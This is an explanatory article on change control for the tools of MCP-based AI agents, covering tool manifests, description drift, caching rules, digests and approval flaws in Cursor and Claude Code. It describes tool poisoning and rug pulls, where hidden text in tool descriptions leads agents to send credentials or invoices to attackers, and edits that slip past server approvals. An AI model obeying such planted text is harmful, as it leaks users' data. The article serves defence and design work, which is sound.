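# Change control for the tools of deployed AI agents

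## Tool manifests and what it means to change one

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions on someone's behalf, such as looking up records, sending messages, editing files or running programs. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software gives it a list of tools, and the model calls one by writing the tool's name and the values to run it with. The model's information about each tool comes almost entirely from a short written definition, so anyone who can edit that definition or the tool's code can change what the agent does.

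Change control is the established engineering practice of deciding who may alter a running system, checking each change before it takes effect, and keeping a record of it. For an agent in production, the practice also has to cover the English descriptions of the agent's tools, which is unusual. A company may strictly control changes to its own code and still let an outside supplier rewrite, overnight, a description that influences which records the agent opens.

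### How definitions reach the model

Agents commonly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. The application that runs the agent is called the host. The MCP documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. A server is a program, on the same machine or a remote one, that offers tools to the host and carries out the calls. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client.

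Suppose a company runs an accounts agent that answers questions about supplier invoices. The host sends each server a `tools/list` message, and each server returns its tool definitions. The full set of definitions, with any versions, permissions and signatures attached, is the tool manifest. The host then places the definitions in the model's context, the text that the model works from. With Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the programming interface builds a system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer wrote. A tool supplier's description therefore appears in the same system prompt as the company's own instructions.

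Now an employee asks whether the company has paid invoice INV-20417. The model compares the request with the tool definitions, picks a tool and writes a call with the arguments filled in. Before sending the call to the server as a `tools/call` message, the host can check it against its policy or ask the employee to confirm it. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context for the model to use in its answer. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require any particular way of providing that control.

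Gaire and colleagues treat the host as the security boundary, since the model never touches a data source directly. A trust boundary is the line past which someone has to check a component's output before relying on it. In this arrangement, the trust boundary lies between the host and the server, and tool definitions cross it every time the host requests the tool list.

### The anatomy of `lookup_invoice`

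The accounts agent's main tool is `lookup_invoice`. Its definition, in the plain-text data format JSON, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "lookup_invoice",
  "description": "Returns the supplier, amount, due date and payment status of one invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Invoice number, e.g. INV-20417"
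      }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The model writes the `name` to call the tool. The name only has to be unique within one server, so a second server could offer its own `lookup_invoice`, and the host would need some way to tell the two apart.

The `description` is free text. The specification labels it "human-readable", although the reader that matters most in practice is the model.

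The `inputSchema` is the part that ordinary software can check. It requires one argument, `invoice_id`, which must be a string, and `additionalProperties: false` rules out any others. The schema also contains some prose for the model, in the argument's description.

The publisher, the person or organisation that releases the server, uses `annotations` to make claims about how the tool behaves. Here the publisher claims that the tool only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat such claims as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true can still delete things.

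A tool's manifest does not contain its code, which is on the server. The specification's list of fields also has no version number for the tool and no fingerprint of its code. The manifest may not match the code even on the day of approval. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, found thousands with wrong parameter meanings or no account of what a tool returns, and attributes this to developers writing the code first and the description last.

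### Four ways to change it

Suppose the operator, the company that runs the agent, approved this definition in January. Any later change to the tool's definition, code, dependencies or behaviour is drift, whether or not it was malicious.

The smallest edit to a tool manifest is a change to the wording of a tool's description. For example, someone might add "amounts are in euros" or "use this first for any payment question" without changing the input rules or the code. The publisher can do this by editing one string, and so can the operator's staff if the host lets them override descriptions. A reviewer who compares the two versions will see the changed sentence but can only guess from the text how a model will respond to it.

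A new schema changes what the model may send. If `lookup_invoice` gains an optional text field named `context`, the model can put a summary of the conversation there, and anything in that field goes to the server. The publisher usually makes this kind of change too, though a generator (any program or model that produces definitions or tool code at runtime) may rebuild a schema whenever the underlying code changes. Schema changes are easier to review because software can flag an added field or a loosened type. Some also cause errors because calls in the old format stop working.

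If a tool's code changes but its definition doesn't, a reviewer who compares definitions won't see the change. `lookup_invoice` could start reading from a test database, or sending a copy of every invoice to a second address, and its JSON would still be identical to January's. The publisher can make this kind of change, and so can the maintainer of any software library the server depends on, who may not know the accounts agent exists. Gaire and colleagues list rogue updates and tampered installers among the ways attackers silently alter a tool's functions or metadata. If the server is remote, the operator may not have a copy of the code to inspect.

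Finally, a new tool may appear. For example, a server that offered `lookup_invoice` may start offering `pay_invoice` as well. The reviewer can read the whole definition but has no earlier version to compare it with. The risk comes partly from the combination of tools, because an agent that could only read invoices can now act on what it reads. The tool's author may be the publisher, the operator or a generator.

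Generators can also make several of these kinds of change at once. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that revises an agent's tools based on the agent's past runs, editing descriptions, rewriting code and adding tools. In one set of tasks, it changed a reservation lookup to also return the booking's age and whether a 24-hour rule still applied. The paper labels each edit as description, code, both or new. An operator reviewing such a batch would want those labels, since each kind of edit needs a different check.

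### What wording alone can do

Measurements show that new wording can be a serious change, even though it alters nothing that executes. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) built pairs of tool listings that differed in one respect. A model saw both listings along with a user's request and had to call exactly one. In the main comparison, one listing carried added praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capability. Each pair ran in both orders, because a tool's position in the list also affects which one a model chooses. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

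The models were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small models from OpenAI. Combining four kinds of praise raised the praised tool's share of calls from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. In application areas that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 percentage points. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped a listing about as much as a single superlative.

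The models also sometimes chose a praised tool that could not do the task. When the tool's numeric limit was too low for the request (such as a 5 MB cap for a 300 MB file), nano chose it in 51% of trials with the praise and 16% without it. Mini chose it in 21% with the praise and 0% without it. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang separated these two kinds of mismatch after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

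The study has other limits. It offered two tools at a time, the preregistered part included no large model, and independent ratings of the praise phrases were still outstanding. In a looser exploratory round, though, all five models favoured the tool with the sales copy, choosing it between 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar preference in a larger model, GPT-4.1. Given two functionally identical tools, one with a boastful sentence added to its description, the model used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

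Publishers don't need to be good copywriters to get this effect, because a language model can do the rewriting. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used one to revise a tool's name and description over ten rounds, with the tool's share of calls as feedback. The share started at about 20%, an even split among five competing tools. The best share reached averaged 81.6% on DeepSeek's chat model and 34.0% on Llama 3.1. This process is close to the common commercial practice of testing two versions of a page and keeping the one that sells more.

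All of this concerns rival tools, but a bad description can also cause problems when an agent has only one tool for a job, as an accounts agent may have for invoices. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the tools in a set of office tasks and compared one model's success, that of Hunyuan-3-High, on the altered and unaltered tasks. False descriptions cut success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one cut it by about 5. In one case, the description wrongly stated that a file reader could open only certain file types. The groups of tasks were tiny, and a drop of 21.1 points across 19 altered tasks is a net loss of about four tasks. The ordering could easily shift in a bigger sample, but the explanation that Xu and colleagues offer is plausible. A missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and raises no error.

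### Tool poisoning and the rug pull

A tool definition can also contain instructions aimed at the model that the user is unlikely to see, though none of those edits added any. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this practice in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. In a test with the code editor Cursor, a poisoned tool for adding numbers led the agent to send private credentials to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show all the data that the call would send.

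The disclosure also covered a poisoned tool on one server whose description changed how the agent used a trusted email tool on another. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, explained in a separate account that most clients join all the tool descriptions into a single prompt. An operator who reviews only `lookup_invoice` can therefore miss text that changes how the agent uses it, because that text may be in the description of another tool in the manifest.

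A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after someone has approved it. Invariant Labs described the version in which a server changes the tool's description, and compared it to attacks on public software package indexes, where a harmless package can turn malicious in a later release. A rug pull can also change the tool's code. Reviewing a tool only at installation, however carefully, doesn't prevent either kind, and the publisher may be entirely honest at the time of the review.

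Microsoft (2026) described a scenario very close to that of the accounts agent. A finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks the banking details on invoices. The team's service owner approves the server for production without a separate security review, and an update later changes the tool's description. According to The Hacker News (2026), the tool's name and visible summary stay the same, but hidden text directs the agent to gather unpaid invoices and attach them to its next call. The scenario is illustrative and has no named victim, though Microsoft also reported seeing the underlying techniques used against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026.

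### Terms for the controls

Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin servers and tools. A pin is a stored version or digest that later copies must match. It is usually a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from exact bytes and that changes if any byte changes. If the accounts agent's host keeps the digest of January's `lookup_invoice` definition, it can detect a new comma in the description but not new code on the server, because the digest was computed only from the definition.

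A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved an exact sequence of bytes. It can tie a tool definition to its publisher, but it is not evidence that the definition is harmless.

Re-approval means that a person or a policy decides again whether a tool may run after it has changed. Microsoft's *MCP03* says that any modification to a tool's description or behaviour should trigger a review. A digest can trigger that review when the description changes. The operator needs another source of evidence to detect changes in behaviour, such as monitoring for network connections that an invoice lookup has no reason to make.

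An audit record shows who changed or called a tool, exactly what they changed or called, when, and under whose authority. The MCP specification advises clients to log tool usage for audit purposes. Such a log would include every call to `lookup_invoice`, but it could omit that someone had rewritten the tool's description a week earlier.

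## How the Model Context Protocol lets a tool list change while an agent runs

Under the revision of MCP released on 28 July 2026, a server may change its tool list at any time, so the definition of `lookup_invoice` that an operator approves in January may change while the agent is still in use. A host can comply fully with the specification and still pass the new definitions to the model without notifying anyone.

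### Fetching the list

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification page that governs `tools/list` requests, allows a server to change its list of tools over time but not to vary it between connections. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this rule arrived in July, when the protocol dropped sessions. The rule helps with change control because an operator can fetch the list from a test machine and expect it to show the same tools that the production agent gets. The list may still vary with the caller's credentials, so a security team that checks it with its own login may get a different list from the one the accounts agent gets.

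Long tool lists arrive in pages, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that all the pages come from the same version of the list. If the publisher updates the server between two page requests, the host can end up with a manifest that is partly old and partly new.

A server that has declared the `listChanged` capability should send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message when its list changes. In the specification, "should" is weaker than "must". The message goes only to clients that have opened a `subscriptions/listen` stream and asked for tool changes. It doesn't include the tool's name or its old or new text, so the client has to fetch the list again and work out what changed. The rule applies when "the list of available tools changes", which leaves it unclear whether a reworded description of an existing tool counts. The message may also have no effect in practice, since MCProspero's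 *RFC 001*, a design note from a company that runs MCP servers, reports that most clients don't implement it.

### Five minutes of old text

People propose changes to MCP in numbered documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. McCaffrey (2026), in *SEP-2549*, argued that many clients and servers struggled to keep notification streams open. A client also couldn't tell a list that changed once a day from one that changed every second. The remedy came from web caching, and the July specification adopted it. Every `tools/list` result must now include two extra fields:

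- `ttlMs` (time to live) is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh.
- `cacheScope` controls sharing. A "private" list stays with one set of credentials, while a shared gateway may store a "public" list and serve it to any user.

A list is fresh while `now < t_received + ttlMs`, where `t_received` is when the client received it. Suppose the accounts agent's host fetches the list at 10:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes). One minute later, the publisher rewrites the description of `lookup_invoice`, and the server sends no notification.

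| Time | Event | Description the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The host fetches the list | Old |
| 10:01 | The publisher rewrites the description | Old |
| 10:03 | An employee asks about an invoice, and the host uses its stored list | Old |
| 10:05 | The stored list goes stale | None until the host next needs the list |
| 10:12 | Another employee asks, and the host fetches the list again | New |

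The host may use the old text for four minutes after the rewrite. It checks freshness when it next needs the list, not automatically at 10:05, because Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) advises clients not to treat the time to live as a polling interval. A notification at 10:01 would have made the stored copy stale immediately if the host was listening. If the server is down at 10:12, the host may keep using the old copy, and the rules set no limit on how long.

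The host may also ignore the timing fields. Clients can choose whether to honour them, according to *Caching hints*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for its Python software kit. The kit sets `ttlMs` to 0 by default, so a list is stale as soon as it arrives. If a server keeps that default, a rewritten tool description can reach the model at the next request.

While the host uses an old tool definition, the model writes calls based on it, but the server may run code that belongs to a different one. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case where this mismatch would cause harm. It compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server, both of which accept a `create_repository` call that gives only a name. Version 1.3.0 creates a public repository, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The test ran the unmodified code of both releases and recorded the resulting requests, without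 creating real repositories.

During a gradual upgrade, a model may get the tool list from one release of a server while its call goes to another. A model that has read the 1.4.0 definition can reasonably leave out the privacy field, but if its call reaches a machine still running 1.3.0, the repository is public. The July revision makes it easier to run servers in a way that allows this, because any request can now reach any copy of a server behind a load balancer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

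### No step for re-approval

At 10:12 the new description enters the model's context. The specification does not require the host to compare it with the old one, show it to anyone or ask for a new decision. The security advice for clients concerns calls: confirming sensitive operations, showing users the inputs, validating results, setting timeouts and logging. An employee who confirms the 10:12 lookup may see the invoice number in the dialog, but the protocol does not require the host to display the sentence that changed at 10:01.

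The security section of SEP-2549 covers only stale lists. McCaffrey considers a misconfigured or malicious server that sets too long a time to live, and rates the risk as minimal because clients can ignore the hint. The adopted caching rules add a warning about "public" lists being shared between users with different credentials. Neither text covers the risk that a refreshed list is worse than the copy it replaces.

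In a rug pull, the stale tool list is the safe one because it still contains the description the operator approved, without the harmful update. McCaffrey's assessment is reasonable for the problem that SEP-2549 set out to solve, but with a short time to live, clients receive a harmful edit as quickly as a useful one. A "public" scope can also spread the harmful edit, since a gateway that stores the rewritten list may serve it to everyone behind it.

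### Why annotations are only hints

The specification requires clients to treat one part of a tool definition, the annotations, as untrusted unless they trust the server. The annotations include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties.

According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during review of the original proposal for annotations how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by making every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to trust their annotations, unlike someone who installed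 a stranger's server. Where safety depends on an annotation being true, the post recommends enforcing it by other means, such as network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code).

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy data and reach outside parties. An update that deletes the annotations should therefore lead a host to apply more safeguards. Adding `readOnlyHint: true` is more worrying, because some hosts skip the confirmation dialog for read-only tools.

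The rule also doesn't specify when to reconsider whether a server is trusted. According to the same post, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. Such a client, having installed the invoice server in January, would still trust whatever information the server provides about its tools in June.

### A published digest for each tool

SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a digest for every tool, so that a host or administrator could pin the approved value and detect a later change. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to the design record *ADR-004* (2026) from MCP Hangar, a vendor that decided to build the feature anyway. The July specification doesn't include it, but that doesn't mean it was rejected. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, even a proposal that goes 180 days without a sponsor only becomes dormant, and a new sponsor can revive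 it.

A host can already compute a digest of any definition it receives without the server's help, and a malicious server could publish a correct digest of its malicious text. The useful part of a standard would therefore be agreement on exactly which bytes to include in the digest.

A check for changed descriptions can raise false alarms if it processes the text inconsistently, and can miss changes if it leaves out whole fields. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) describes recomputing stored digests of server descriptions without stripping the surrounding whitespace, which the original program had stripped. The check produced 34 false reports of outdated text out of 781. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 found that pinning only what the approval dialog had displayed caught 1 of 8 changes.

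Somebody also has to approve the first digest. MCP Hangar requires an administrator to do so, and rejected automatic pinning of whatever a server first sends as a security risk. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) recommends automatic pinning for server addresses and software packages, with an alert on any later change. Automatic pinning takes no effort but accepts any malicious content already in the first copy. For a production agent that handles invoices, somebody ought to read the first definition anyway, so MCP Hangar's rule adds little work, but individual users with twenty servers will probably not read twenty manifests.

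A published digest would still cover only a tool's definition, not the code behind it, and signatures on definitions have the same limit. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes two releases of the reference server for Git that handled a call differently even though the relevant definition was the same.

### Interceptors in the message path

SEP-1763 proposes interceptors, components that sit in the path of MCP messages. An interceptor can be a validator, which passes or fails a message, or a mutator, which rewrites it. A validator could compare each `tools/list` result with approved digests and block a changed definition before it reaches the model.

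The proposal dates from November 2025. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), the original issue closed on 22 April 2026 and a pull request with a revised design replaced it. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* lists the work as a draft, and WorkOS still described it as one in August. The working group responsible has leaders from Bloomberg, Saxo Bank and Nordstrom. It argues that companies keep building gateways and proxies that don't work with one another. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), for instance, is a separate draft specification with its own function for detecting changed schemas.

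Interceptors create a change-control problem of their own, because a mutator that can remove personal data from a message can also rewrite a tool description. Whoever configures the mutator can therefore alter the agent's tools, as the publisher can. The revised design also includes a `failOpen` policy, under which traffic continues when an interceptor breaks. That suits a component that trims long responses, but a rug-pull check that fails open gives no protection during the failure. Even if the standard were accepted, it would only provide a place to put the check, and operators would still have to write the rule that a changed definition needs approval.

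### Version numbers and reworded sentences

The public MCP registry, a catalogue from which people install servers, already requires a version for each publication, and the publisher can't change that version afterwards. But the version identifies the whole server. A publisher can deprecate a listing but not a single tool (API Evangelist, 2026). Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no field for them.

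Draft guidance would extend versioning to tools. According to the summary in Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), tool names should stay stable across minor versions, a breaking schema change should require a new major version, and a server must not change a tool's behaviour without changing its name or version.

This follows semantic versioning, in which a publisher raises the first of three numbers when a change would break existing callers, the second for new features that leave them working, and the third for fixes. The convention suits programs because they don't read the documentation and mostly just need their calls to keep working. A language model, however, reads the documentation every time. A publisher who adds "use this first for any payment question" breaks no caller and could honestly call the edit a fix, yet Wang's experiments showed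 that wording alone can change which tool a model picks. The GitHub change went from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0, which conventionally means that existing callers are unaffected, and their calls did still work, but the upgrade determined whether strangers could read the repository.

Raising the major version for every rewording wouldn't solve this, since a corrected typo would then look as serious as a deleted argument. Different kinds of change also occur together, and a single version number can't show which ones a release contains. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with evolving servers, has separate categories for a reworded tool description and a reworded parameter, and others that combine new wording with new parameters.

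MCProspero's own system uses compatibility to decide how much attention a change gets. After a breaking change, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. If there are new tools, it mentions them at a convenient moment. New behavioural instructions take effect without the user's knowledge. This is convenient for a company keeping its customers' agents up to date, but it is close to backwards as change control, because a change in instructions produces no error that would alert anyone later. The server also delivers these updates through tool responses, so a host that only compares tool definitions would miss them.

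### How often definitions change

The best figures come from Kraishan, who took a snapshot of all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan classed as silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2%), the address moved to a different host under the same registry name.

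Most of these changes were probably less sinister than the word "silent" suggests. Any rewritten description counts, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten descriptions. The 51.1% covers only servers with more than one version, and the share across the whole registry is about 21%.

Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found less movement. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something in their record and 3.3% changed the description. Multiplying up the daily rate would have put the first figure at about 36%, because it assumes that each change hits a new server, but the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. Re-checking the 5% of the registry that had changed most in the past caught only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti therefore recommends a new check whenever a description's digest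 changes, along with periodic sweeps of the whole catalogue.

Both studies measured catalogue entries, in which the description is a summary of at most 100 characters. Neither measured how often live servers change the definitions they return to `tools/list`, which is the rate an operator would most want to know. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to live behaviour by sending the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though their version pins hadn't changed. The sample is small, and a different response isn't necessarily harmful.

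### Versioning, re-approval or security event

The Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group vets security topics and passes them to the groups responsible for each part of the protocol. Its charter includes the question of whether a change to a tool, schema or behaviour after approval is a versioning, re-approval or security event. The classification determines who has to act on the change.

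The argument for versioning is that nearly all changes are honest. Publishers have to fix bugs, and Kraishan expects that most of the 370 address changes were routine migrations. A scan of source code from 14,353 servers found no overt tool poisoning, although it could have missed disguised instructions. If most changes are repairs, operators mainly need a clear history and a machine-readable comparison of versions, which Kraishan wants the registry to provide. However, publishers choose their own version labels, so a dishonest publisher will label a harmful change as a safe one.

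Supporters of re-approval can reply that after a change the agent runs on text that nobody approved. Kraishan takes this view of address changes and would treat them as breaking releases that require new consent. The usual worry is that people will stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Going by Bharti's figures, the load could be bearable. An operator with ten servers that changed at the registry's average rate would see about one altered record a month and one altered description every three months. Live definitions may well change faster, and one very active server could account for most of the requests.

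Treating a change as a security event means suspending the tool, keeping both versions as evidence and then investigating. This makes most sense when a server moves to an unfamiliar host, because neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding in the code scan, but suspects that both the changes and the findings reflect immature development practices. If the security team investigated every minor text correction, it would soon have no time to investigate takeovers.

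For an agent in production, re-approval looks like the right default for any changed definition, because the model acts on the definition. A version label can help the reviewer decide how closely to look. A change under a version that was supposed to be fixed should trigger the security response, because either the publisher has broken the rules or somebody else has gained access. The Interest Group can't impose any of this by itself. Its role is to pass validated work to other groups, so a binding rule would need a proposal like the ones for digests and interceptors.

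## Approvals that outlived what was approved in Claude Code and Cursor

MCP has no re-approval step, so each host decides how long an approval lasts. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the code editor Cursor both ask developers for approval before a server starts. Researchers found approvals in both products that stayed valid after the configuration had changed. Cursor's developers fixed the problem within two weeks, while Anthropic replied that its product was working as designed.

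A host reads a server's configuration before it loads the server's tool definitions. A software project can include a file listing the servers its developers use. The file gives a web address for each remote server and, for each local one, a command that the host runs on the developer's machine to start it. Anyone who edits that command can replace the server and all its tools, and the new code runs with the developer's permissions. Teams often keep the file in a shared repository, so a colleague's edit arrives with the next routine update.

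### Approval by name in Cursor

Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it found that server in a project's configuration. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name. If someone later changed the command or its arguments but kept the name, Cursor would run the new command without a prompt every time the user opened the project. The attacker needed a way to edit the file, such as write access to the shared repository, and a colleague who had already approved a harmless version.

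The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt. The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025).

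### Two kinds of approval in Claude Code

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder when they first open it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also asks in interactive sessions before using servers from the project's configuration file, `.mcp.json`. Researchers have reported a problem with each kind of approval.

Claude Code's server approval had nearly the same flaw as Cursor's. In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt tested two versions of Claude Code and found that both stored only the name of an approved server, leaving no record of the command the user had approved. The original prompt displayed the command and its arguments, but later launches checked only the name, so an edit could replace everything else in the entry. Anthropic closed Belt's report without treating it as a vulnerability, reasoning that anyone who can get an edit into a project's files is already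 significantly trusted within that project.

Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026) describes an open-source maintainer who approves a project's folder as trusted and starts using Claude Code there. Months later, a stranger offers a bug fix on a separate branch, a parallel version of the project's files. The maintainer switches to that branch to review it and opens Claude Code. If the branch contains a new `.mcp.json`, Claude Code starts the servers listed in it before the maintainer types anything. Nobody had approved those servers, and the file didn't exist when the maintainer trusted the folder.

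Breen reports that no prompt appeared, which doesn't fit the documentation. The project's own settings may have approved its servers, since Claude Code accepts such approvals once the folder is trusted. But Breen doesn't mention such a setting, so the discrepancy remains.

Anthropic told Breen that the security boundary is the decision to trust the folder. In its view, that decision covers the repository's configuration and anything later checked out into the folder, including other branches. The prompt is not meant to protect users from a malicious branch of a repository they already trust.

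There is no sign that Anthropic has changed this since. The additions and changes in Anthropic's changelog from 17 September to 10 November 2026 include no new prompt for an edited `.mcp.json`. As of late November, the documentation's passage on project servers describes the first approval and a command for resetting approvals, but no prompt after an edit. But Belt tested only up to version 2.1.63, and the documentation now refers to version 2.1.324, so Anthropic may have fixed this without announcing it, as Cursor did.

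### Whether trust in a project covers its future

There are good reasons for Anthropic's position. A trusted project already contains build scripts and tests that developers run without rereading them after every update. Someone who can edit `.mcp.json` can usually edit those too, so a prompt about changes to that one file would block only one of many routes of attack. Teams also have code review, an established control in which a colleague reads each change before it joins the main version. According to Anthropic's security page, engineers check the list of allowed servers into source control, where such reviews happen.

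Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reporting the same pattern in February 2026 to Anthropic, OpenAI (for its Codex agent) and Google (for Gemini CLI). All three declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot all start a project's servers as soon as the user trusts the project's folder. Adversa AI concluded that this was an industry convention rather than one vendor's bug.

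Breen's scenario is the hardest one for this view. Code review can't protect a maintainer who opens the branch to review it, because the server's command runs before anyone has read it. The comparison with build scripts also fails, since a reviewer has to choose to run a build script, whereas opening Claude Code is enough to start a server.

Anthropic also cited Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust feature as a precedent. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* describes the feature as a way to decide whether a folder's code may run without the user's explicit approval. According to Anthropic, newly downloaded files don't trigger the trust prompt again. But Visual Studio Code has a separate rule for MCP servers. According to its documentation, as quoted by Mindgard, users must confirm that they trust a server when they add it or change its configuration, which is the control Breen and Belt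 asked for.

Mindgard adds that a project's contributors change over time. An approval given in January also covers edits by a contractor who joins in July. A reviewer may miss one altered word in a forty-file change, especially if they don't know that the word determines which program starts.

Anthropic's position seems reasonable for changes that colleagues have reviewed and merged, but weak for branches that nobody has reviewed. It also fits poorly with Claude Code's separate server prompt, which would be unnecessary if trusting a folder covered every server it will ever contain. If developers do need to approve each server's command, their approval ought to lapse when the command changes.

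### One edit under four approval rules

Suppose the accounts agent's developers run the invoice server on their own machines, and their project's `.mcp.json` contains this entry:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "invoices": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["invoice-server.js"],
      "env": { "INVOICE_API": "https://invoices.example.com" }
    }
  }
}
```

A developer approves the server in January. In June, someone changes the address to `https://invoices.example.net` and leaves the rest alone. The server now gets its invoice data from somewhere else. Whether the developer hears about it depends on what the host attached the January approval to:

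- **The name.** The host doesn't ask again, because the server is still called `invoices`.
- **The file path.** The host doesn't ask again, because the file is in the same place. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a rule of this kind, with one question per folder. Its dialog does list the servers it finds there, so the first decision is better informed.
- **The command line.** The host doesn't ask again, because it would still run `node invoice-server.js`.
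- **A digest of the whole entry.** The host asks again, because the address is part of the entry.

Other edits give different results:

| Edit | Name | File path | Command line | Digest of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New address in `env` | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
| Different script in `args` | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Server renamed | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
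| Same file copied to a new folder | No prompt | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Code inside `invoice-server.js` rewritten | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

LangChain's coding agent combines these rules. It stores a fingerprint of each approved server definition and ties it to one copy of the project, so it asks for approval again after an edit or in a fresh copy. Mindgard found that Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel old approvals, so adding that check wouldn't need much new code.

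None of the four rules detects a rewritten script. Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in how Codex handles hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Codex asks the user to review a hook's exact definition, but not the contents of the file it runs. Mindgard's proposed fix would also compute digests of the files that a configuration refers to. This would cover `invoice-server.js`, but not a package that the command downloads at each start or a remote server's tool definitions. The host would still need to pin those separately.

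### Whether people would read the prompts

Mindgard reports that OpenAI objected that asking for approval again after every change could lead people to stop reading the prompts. The prompts would also overlap if several developer tools each added their own. Breen concedes that some users would click through a warning about a changed file.

Research on older security warnings supports the worry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites findings that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. It also notes that nobody had previously studied how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

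*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 70% of the 147 developers who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the comparison doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that warning developers about the risks will make them review actions more closely. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

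These figures count people, so they don't mean that 70% of prompts go unread. They also concern requests to approve an agent's actions, which can come up throughout a task. A prompt about a changed server would be much rarer. Mindgard argues that project configurations stay the same for months and that most developers would see no such prompts in an ordinary week. That is plausible, but Mindgard gives no measurements, and a project that is still adding servers would produce more prompts.

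The number of other prompts probably matters more. In a bug report titled *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, a Cursor user describes a server whose tools, about 30 of them, required approval on every call, which left "Run Everything" as the only workable setting. In Claude Code, by contrast, interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default since 28 September 2026, so a classifier handles many of the permission requests that would otherwise go to the user. Developers who see fewer routine requests may pay more attention to an unusual one about a changed server.

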